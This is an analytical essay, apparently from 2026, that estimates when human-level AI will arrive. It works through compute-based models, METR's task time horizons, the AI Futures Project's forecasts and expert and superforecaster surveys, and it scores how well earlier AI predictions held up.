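The model then combines the two parts year by year. If the largest affordable run in some year is 10^32 effective FLOP, and the distribution gives a 30% chance that TAI needs no more than that, the chance of affordable TAI by that year is 30%. The yearly chances form a rising curve. In Cotra's 2020 report, the curve reached 50% in 2052, and other assumptions gave years from 2036 to 2100.

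In 2022, Cotra moved her personal median to about 2040. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems. Her most recent statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), doesn't include a new median. In it, she says that AI research at the developer Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's safety policy.

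### An effective-compute calculation

The date when affordable computation reaches a given requirement depends on three numbers: the requirement *R*, today's effective compute *C*, and the factor *g* by which effective compute grows each year. The number of years left is:

log(*R*/*C*) / log(*g*)

Davidson puts the largest training run as of September 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 10.7-fold annual growth rate that Astral Codex Ten reported, the largest run would reach about 10^30 effective FLOP by the end of 2026. Much of that increase comes from better algorithms, so no company has performed that many operations in one run.

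Now take a requirement of 10^36, which is a million times higher. At 10.7-fold growth, closing the gap takes 6/1.03, or 5.8 years, and the lines cross in late 2032. The table shows how the year changes with the growth rate and the requirement:

| Growth a year from 2027 | 10^33 FLOP | 10^36 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | 2029 | 2032 | 2037 |
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 2032 | 2037 | 2046 |
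| Twofold | 2036 | 2046 | 2063 |

In the middle column, the date falls after 2042 if average growth is below about 2.5-fold a year. In the last column, which uses the evolutionary estimate, the date falls in a different band in each row. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement moves the date by about three years at the recent growth rate, and by ten years at twofold growth.

A constant growth rate is a simplification, because spending on training can't outgrow the economy forever. Cotra's model had growth slow down, which is one reason her median was later than a constant rate would suggest.

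Many critics doubt that the brain or evolution has any bearing on what a machine needs. Aircraft do not use the same energy as birds, and a developer with plenty of computing power might still lack the right algorithm. The numbers above are some evidence for the second point. Effective compute passed 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for a human childhood, in about 2021, but TAI did not follow.

Cotra's work builds on Holden Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms, but in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the method as a way to set limits on the plausible dates. This is reasonable for the upper limit, since it would be surprising if training an AI took more computation than the whole of evolution, which had no designer. But this limit applies to the computation a workable method needs,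 and it can't show how long people will take to find one.

### METR's time horizon

A trend in computing power doesn't directly measure what AI can do. METR measures that with the time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half of the time.

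METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software checks the result. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which has this form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

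Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a *b* of 1 has an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chances vary from task to task. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was a little over two hours, METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

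The estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, and the others from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the example above because METR re-estimated it with the new tasks.

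The doubling time depends on the starting year and the set of tasks. With the larger set, METR found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

Turning this into a date requires a target, such as a working year of about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. Counting from May 2026, the 89-day trend reaches it in January 2028, the 131-day trend in November 2028 and the 196-day trend in early 2030. The date would fall after the start of 2042 only if the doubling time were longer than about 820 days, more than four times the longest of the three.

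The measurements that seem to give strong support to the early band are already close to their ceiling. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger set of tasks nearly saturated, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. Extending the line to 2,000 hours therefore means extrapolating to tasks more than 100 times longer than those METR can measure well.

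Unlike much ordinary work, the tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and they require no knowledge of a particular workplace. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up in measures of programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, which lets developers train models on such problems.

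METR's newest evaluations are meant to cover more of this gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

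In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He concludes that models handle far shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply. He also finds that the length of real-world tasks OpenAI's models can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predict.

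In reply to the general point, METR says it found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons were very different. If horizons are shorter on real work than on the tests only by a constant factor, the effect on the date is small. Horizons 100 times shorter would mean 6.6 more doublings, or about two and a half years at 131 days each. Slower growth matters far more because it lengthens every remaining doubling. Naam's comparison of growth rates is therefore more important than his comparison of levels, though it covers only a few months at one company.

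### AI that speeds up AI research

A straight trend leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Model, built by the group that published *AI 2027*, includes this as a feedback loop in which more effective compute produces better AI, better AI speeds up research, and faster research increases effective compute sooner.

An invented example shows the size of this effect. Suppose a milestone is 20 years away at the historical pace of progress, counting from the start of 2027. It then arrives in 2047, in the middle band. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the pace then stays constant, the wait is 11.8 years and the milestone arrives in 2038. If the pace also doubles with every three years' worth of progress, the wait shrinks to two and a half years and the milestone arrives in 2029.

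That last assumption can't hold indefinitely, because it implies unlimited progress in just over two and a half years. The date from the real model depends heavily on its estimates of how quickly research gets harder and how much AI helps.

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute this would take. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead revised the model's inputs in April (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

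His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On a plain exponential trend, the second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He made that change because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, so a large part of the move came from his judgment, not the measured trend.

The modellers admit that the required horizon is the weakest part of this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, or how much faster AI makes those companies' software engineers.

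They prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. The method subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that zero means no help, and extrapolates the growth of the result. For example, if AI now makes engineers twice as fast and an Automated Coder would make them 17 times as fast, the result has to rise from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings. If each doubling takes six months, the Automated Coder is two years away. Uplift is more closely related to the milestone than test scores are, but it is harder to measure, and engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them.

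### The November 2026 version

The latest version uses a new measurement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

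*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They ran the existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones with no AI.

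The modellers compared this with simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research skill without further acceleration gave July or September 2027, and extending engineers' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. They now all expect this milestone to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

The November result is based on a speed-up that was unlikely under the model. Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only the matching futures is the standard way to update a probability, but it works well only if the model is roughly right. An observation this unexpected could also mean that the model is wrong, in which case its rarest futures are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach a firm conclusion.

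The measurement is also uncertain. According to Infobae, METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The speed-up of 1.7 put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress as of July was only about 75% as fast as the scenario.

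Lifland and colleagues reply that the simpler methods also point to 2027 or 2028, so the conclusion does not depend on the full model. This agreement supports their conclusion, but several of those methods use the same recent acceleration or other evidence from Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the result.

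An error of a year or two would not change the band, since even mid-2028 is more than 13 years before 2042. The step from automated research to HLMI is more uncertain. The model's later milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, covers white-collar work. HLMI also includes physical work, and automating that depends on factories, materials and testing as well as research.

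## What do forecasters expect now, and how much falls in each range?

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The earliest come from people who think AI is already speeding up its own development. The latest come from a panel of experts who see a one-in-five chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100. Most of these forecasts cover only desk work, so they should give earlier dates than forecasts of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it.

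### The expert panel

At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in the eighth LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

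The institute also asks its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Superforecasters, who have a reputation for doubting dramatic predictions about AI, raised their ratings more than experts did. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts.

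### Platforms, markets and forecasting teams

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into one. As of early 2026, nearly 2,000 users collectively gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

According to Longterm Wiki, the question behind such dates requires a single AI system to pass a very hard Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, average 90% on a broad academic exam and solve 90% of a set of coding problems at the first attempt. Assembling the car takes some physical skill, which most definitions of AGI leave out. A system could pass all four parts and still be unable to do many jobs.

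The Metaculus date moved much earlier after 2020, then somewhat later. It was roughly 2070 in 2020, according to TechBullion, and around mid-2030 when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was current. By July 2025 it was 2033, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, and it was still 2033 in early 2026.

Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, defines AGI using only a stricter version of the Turing test. Samotsvety (2023) counts AGI as having arrived when someone develops a system that can pass as human while judges seriously try to identify it. The human it competes against is in the top 5% of people and can consult experts. In January 2023, the team gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2041. TechBullion reports that eight members updated the forecast in January 2026 but gives no new year, and it may have misdated the 2023 update. It also gives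 the wrong forecast year, 2040, for AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

People who bet money were more cautious about the next year or two. In the same round-up, the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. Another market, Kalshi, put the chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030 at 40%. That figure covers only one company, so the chance for any company should be higher.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a much earlier date than AI Impacts for a question with almost the same wording. It gives the results of a forecasting contest about AI in 2025, with 413 people on its leaderboard. Their median for HLMI was 2030, but the contest defined HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. A Metaculus question from the same community also requires the AI to be cheaper than human workers, and has an estimate of 11 April 2028.

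### The shortest forecasts

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call such AI Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the closest of their milestones to HLMI. The range reflects different answers within the team.

Their dates have changed a lot in a short time. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had just delayed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, and that Daniel Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. By November, Eli Lifland had moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. All of these dates fall in the early range, at least eight years before it ends in 2042, so the changes don't move any forecast into a different range.

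Mowshowitz thinks the group has gone slightly too far, but he would still be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had tried to slow progress.

Leaders of AI companies also expect AGI, or something like it, within a few years. TechBullion lists several statements from early 2026:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AGI was likely within a few years, and possibly by 2027.
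- Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expected human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months of February 2026.
- Elon Musk of xAI, who had earlier predicted AGI by 2025, said it could arrive by the end of 2026.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave it about a 50% chance by 2030.

The newest statement is from Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, who in late November 2026 raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. This followed a run of scientific results produced with AI, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom TechBullion quotes as a sceptic, thinks AGI is about ten years away, which is still in the early band.

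Few of these statements come with a test that would show whether they were right. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic credit for making a prediction at all, but had to work out what would count as the "powerful AI" the company expected. It concluded the prediction was unlikely to come true. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made an even vaguer prediction in October 2026, which reads simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report grades its own predictions each year but has not defined AGI, so it is unclear how it will grade this one.

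### Dividing a forecast into the three bands

LEAP's forecast is detailed enough to divide among the date ranges. It doesn't give probabilities for 2042 or 2062, so the calculation again assumes that the probability grows evenly between the published years on either side.

The chance of high-level machine intelligence is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it is 31.8% by 2042 (25% plus 3/11 of 25%) and 70% by 2062 (50% plus 12/15 of 25%).

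These figures apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which has an 80% chance. Multiplying them by 80% gives about a 25% chance of arrival by 2042, the early band, and 56% by 2062, which puts 31% in the middle band. The late band has the remaining 44%, with 24% for arrival between 2062 and 2100 and 20% for arrival after 2100 or never.

The same method works for several older surveys. Zhang and colleagues published a table of probabilities from their 2019 survey, which gives about 21%, 31% and 47% (these add up to 99% because of rounding). For AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the last point in the calculation is 80% by 2110.

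The estimate for Metaculus is rougher, because TechBullion gives only the years by which the chance reaches 25% and 50%. In the 2024 forecast that Longterm Wiki quotes, the 75% year was about two and a half times as far from the median as the 25% year was. If the early 2026 forecast had the same shape, its 75% year would be about 2043, and the chance by 2042 would be a little over 70%.

The only available figure from the AI Futures Project is the chance of TED-AI before 2028. The chance before 2042 must be at least as high, and is probably much higher.

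| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median year | Early | Middle | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, AI authors, 2017 | AI that can do most professions | 2061 | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | AI that can do over 90% of paid tasks | 2060 | 21% | 31% | 47% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI that can do every task | 2047 | 40% | 17% | 43% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that can do nearly all desk work | about 2058 | 25% | 31% | 44% |
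| Metaculus, early 2026 | AI that passes a set of four tests | 2033 | roughly 70% | roughly 30% with late | – |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | – | at least 35–65% | – | – |

(LEAP's median here includes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.)

In both the 2019 survey and the LEAP forecast, the median year is in the middle band, but that band has less than a third of the probability, and the late band is the most likely. Someone who read only the median would probably plan for the middle band and have more than a two-thirds chance of being wrong, even if the forecast's probabilities were accurate.

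LEAP's forecast is so spread out that no 20-year period, wherever it starts, contains much more than a third of the probability. The period with the most is roughly 2030 to 2050, with about 34%.

The 2023 survey is a more extreme case, since its median is in the middle band but that band has only 17% of the probability. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the calculation spreads the probability evenly to 2110, while the averaged curve rises fastest just after 2047 and then flattens.

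### How exact are the percentages?

LEAP's shares of 25%, 31% and 44% assume that the probability grows evenly between the published figures. Without that assumption, we know only that the chance by 2042 is between 20% and 40%, and the chance by 2062 is between 40% and 60%. The 2042 to 2062 range could therefore hold anything from almost nothing to 40%. A forecast with such sudden jumps would be strange, but shares within five percentage points of each other should count as equal.

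Multiplying two medians is also risky, because the median answers may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of arriving by 2042. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 30%, gives 24%, which is also the median of the experts' own overall chances of arrival by 2042 (57%, 24% and 3%). But if the second set of answers were 30%, 10% and 60%, in that order, the overall chances would be about 29%, 8% and 18%. Their median would be 18%, although the medians of the two sets of answers would be the same as before.

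The table's figures from AI Impacts and from Zhang and colleagues are averages of many people's probabilities, while LEAP's are medians. LEAP's results suggest that this matters. On average, its experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least as great as agriculture's, but the calculation above, which uses medians, gives only a 22% chance of AGI by then. Some experts may expect an enormous impact without AGI, but part of the gap could come from comparing an average with a median.

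The LEAP question is also about when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. If agreement came three years after AGI, the shares would be 31%, 29% and 40%, putting the early band slightly ahead of the middle one.

HLMI in the strict sense includes physical work. Counting that work would move the shares in the other direction, taking probability away from the early range. Nobody on the panel gave a date that includes physical work, so the size of any correction would be a guess.

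### Why do the groups disagree?

Different definitions explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI must match top human experts, while LEAP's AGI must beat only the 90th-percentile professional. TED-AI is harder in most respects, so it should come later. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts give their easier target only a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP also requires a product on the market and a panel's agreement, but these requirements are unlikely to account for more than a few years of the difference.

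The two forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back. Before that, only some of its forecasters had assumed this. LEAP's question has no such condition, so its experts could allow for regulation, a war or a voluntary pause. Someone who accepted a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 without a slowdown, but saw a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, would put the overall chance at 35%. That sizeable reduction would still leave most of the gap between the forecasts unexplained.

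Who takes part seems to matter more. People join AI forecasting contests, or write regular updates on AI timelines, because they already think the subject is important and urgent. The Forecasting Research Institute instead looks for leading scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, many of whom have never published a timeline.

A person's profession may matter less than this kind of self-selection. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how likely they thought slow, moderate and rapid progress were by 2030. The groups gave fairly similar answers, though the superforecasters were somewhat more conservative, but people within each group disagreed widely. Replacing economists with AI specialists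 would therefore change a forecast only a little, but it could change by decades if enthusiastic AI specialists replaced doubtful ones.

Incentives are harder to measure. A company that says AGI is near may find it easier to attract investors and staff, and Klement suspects that AI specialists' optimism about economic growth is partly "talking your own book". But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. The AI Futures Project also has an incentive to forecast early dates, because it wants companies to pause or slow down and an early date makes that more urgent. Yet at the end of 2025 it published later dates, which did not help its cause and led to headlines about a delayed doomsday.

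Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't, including how well their unreleased models work. This could justify earlier dates, but the leaders still disagree with each other. Legg and Hassabis helped found the same company and presumably see much the same evidence, yet before November, Legg's 50% date was 2028 and Hassabis's was 2030. They may define AGI differently.

The date of a forecast matters because opinion has moved quickly in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how expected arrival dates moved earlier in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the second half of 2025, they moved back again, ending up later than before those models appeared. AI Impacts collected its latest answers near the start of the first shift, and Metaculus's forecast of 2033 comes from just after the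 second shift.

LEAP's experts answered in spring 2026, before METR's study of Anthropic and the mathematical results of the autumn. Their near-term expectations already looked too low before the survey ended. The median expert forecast that the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with more than seven months of the year left.

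The same experts did not expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate until 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. If the panel repeated its AGI question now, the date would probably be earlier, though perhaps not by much, because AI researchers have changed their forecasts for particular tasks before without changing their date for HLMI. New information can't fully explain the disagreement, because everyone who followed the subject in November could read METR's report, and Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project still drew different conclusions from it.

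## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This was almost a forecast of HLMI by 1985, and it was badly wrong. Nobody can score a forecast of 2042 or 2060 yet. But the people who make such forecasts also predict nearer events, such as test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries, and many of those predictions can now be scored.

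Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 29 failed predictions made between 1950 and 2025, but it can't show how common failure is because it leaves out successes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes both. It had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was correct. The other four overestimated how soon AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents. The site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, so bold ones are over-represented.

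### Milestones in the researcher surveys

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers forecast dates for 32 narrow tasks as well as HLMI. In June 2023, the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and six later. Only one, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, had missed the date by which they were 90% sure of success.

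Levermore (2023) reached a similar conclusion using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers' 2016 forecasts scored 0.21. Levermore also tested whether the forecasts were too early or too late overall. The score worsened to about 0.27 when every predicted wait was multiplied by 1.5, and to 0.29 when every wait was divided by 1.5 instead. As of early 2023, the forecasts had no clear bias in either direction.

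The 2022 survey did much worse. Alexander found that nine of the same milestones had happened by June 2023, all before the researchers' median dates. This is weaker evidence against the survey than it seems, because the earliest of those dates was 2024, so any milestone reached by June 2023 had to be early.

ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to beat top poker players in 2027, but it had done so in 2019.

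Alexander thinks respondents partly choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. Over the six years between surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. This habit causes little error while progress is steady, but a large error when a task that seems five years away is only months away.

Levermore judged that progress had been faster than researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. In 2016, for example, researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. No machine could do this by mid-2023, and respondents to the 2022 survey had moved the date to 2027.

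The largest miss was in mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected this by 2037. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the field's most famous open problem, 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

### Superforecasters on AI benchmarks

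The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. They spent four months forecasting AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of their 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI systems' performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to the result that occurred:

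| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by much more. Better language models were behind all four results, so the surprises were not independent.

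The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general habit of doubting new technology doesn't explain their mistakes about AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

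The tournament's long-range forecasts were very cautious. In a follow-up survey, described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and experts of all kinds gave it 25%. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

This forecast can't be scored yet, but there are reasons to doubt it. During the tournament, about 30 superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. It is hard to see why AGI by 2070 should be less likely than Bostrom declaring by 2050 that it exists. The follow-up survey also offered no reward for accuracy.

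Superforecasters as a group have since changed their forecast considerably. The spring 2026 LEAP forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, though much of the difference from their earlier forecast may come from LEAP's definition of AGI, which is easier to meet.

### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

LEAP asks its panel about near-term results as well as AGI. Three of its forecasts already look too slow:

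| Question | Survey | Median expert's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or gives substantial help | August–September 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

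The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented below it that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so the jump in the score exaggerates the jump in ability. But the experts were forecasting the score, and AI reached the score they expected for 2030 more than four years early. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, possibly because the problems on the test change over time.

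The panel seems to have expected growth in time horizons to slow down. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every 216 days, which is slower than even METR's long-run trend of every 196 days. If it kept doubling every 131 days, as it has since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. Todd, who is also on the panel, forecast six hours.

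The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts about them, and Tetlock and Karger (2025) reported a median forecast of 60% in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The forecast was wrong about timing, though giving 60% to an event that happens is not in itself a failure. If the 60% is spread evenly up to the end of 2040, only about five percentage points fall before the date of the proof.

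Others were further off. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and he reports that the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected such a problem to be solved around 2054. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did expect it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Benchmarks, revenue and public opinion in 2025

People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI scored 421 participants in the contest about AI in 2025 whose median date for HLMI was 2030. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These were their median forecasts for the end of the year:

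| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
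| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On benchmarks, the contestants underestimated progress on cybersecurity and computer use, slightly overestimated it on software bugs, and were almost exactly right about the other two. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while forecasts were coming in, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and these errors partly offset each other in the overall forecast.

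The contestants still did well compared with LEAP's panel. In August 2025, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The contestants had predicted a higher score for the end of 2025. By September 2026, the actual score was 94%.

Contestants did worst on the revenue question. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Contestants were also too confident about revenue. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer for the benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue.

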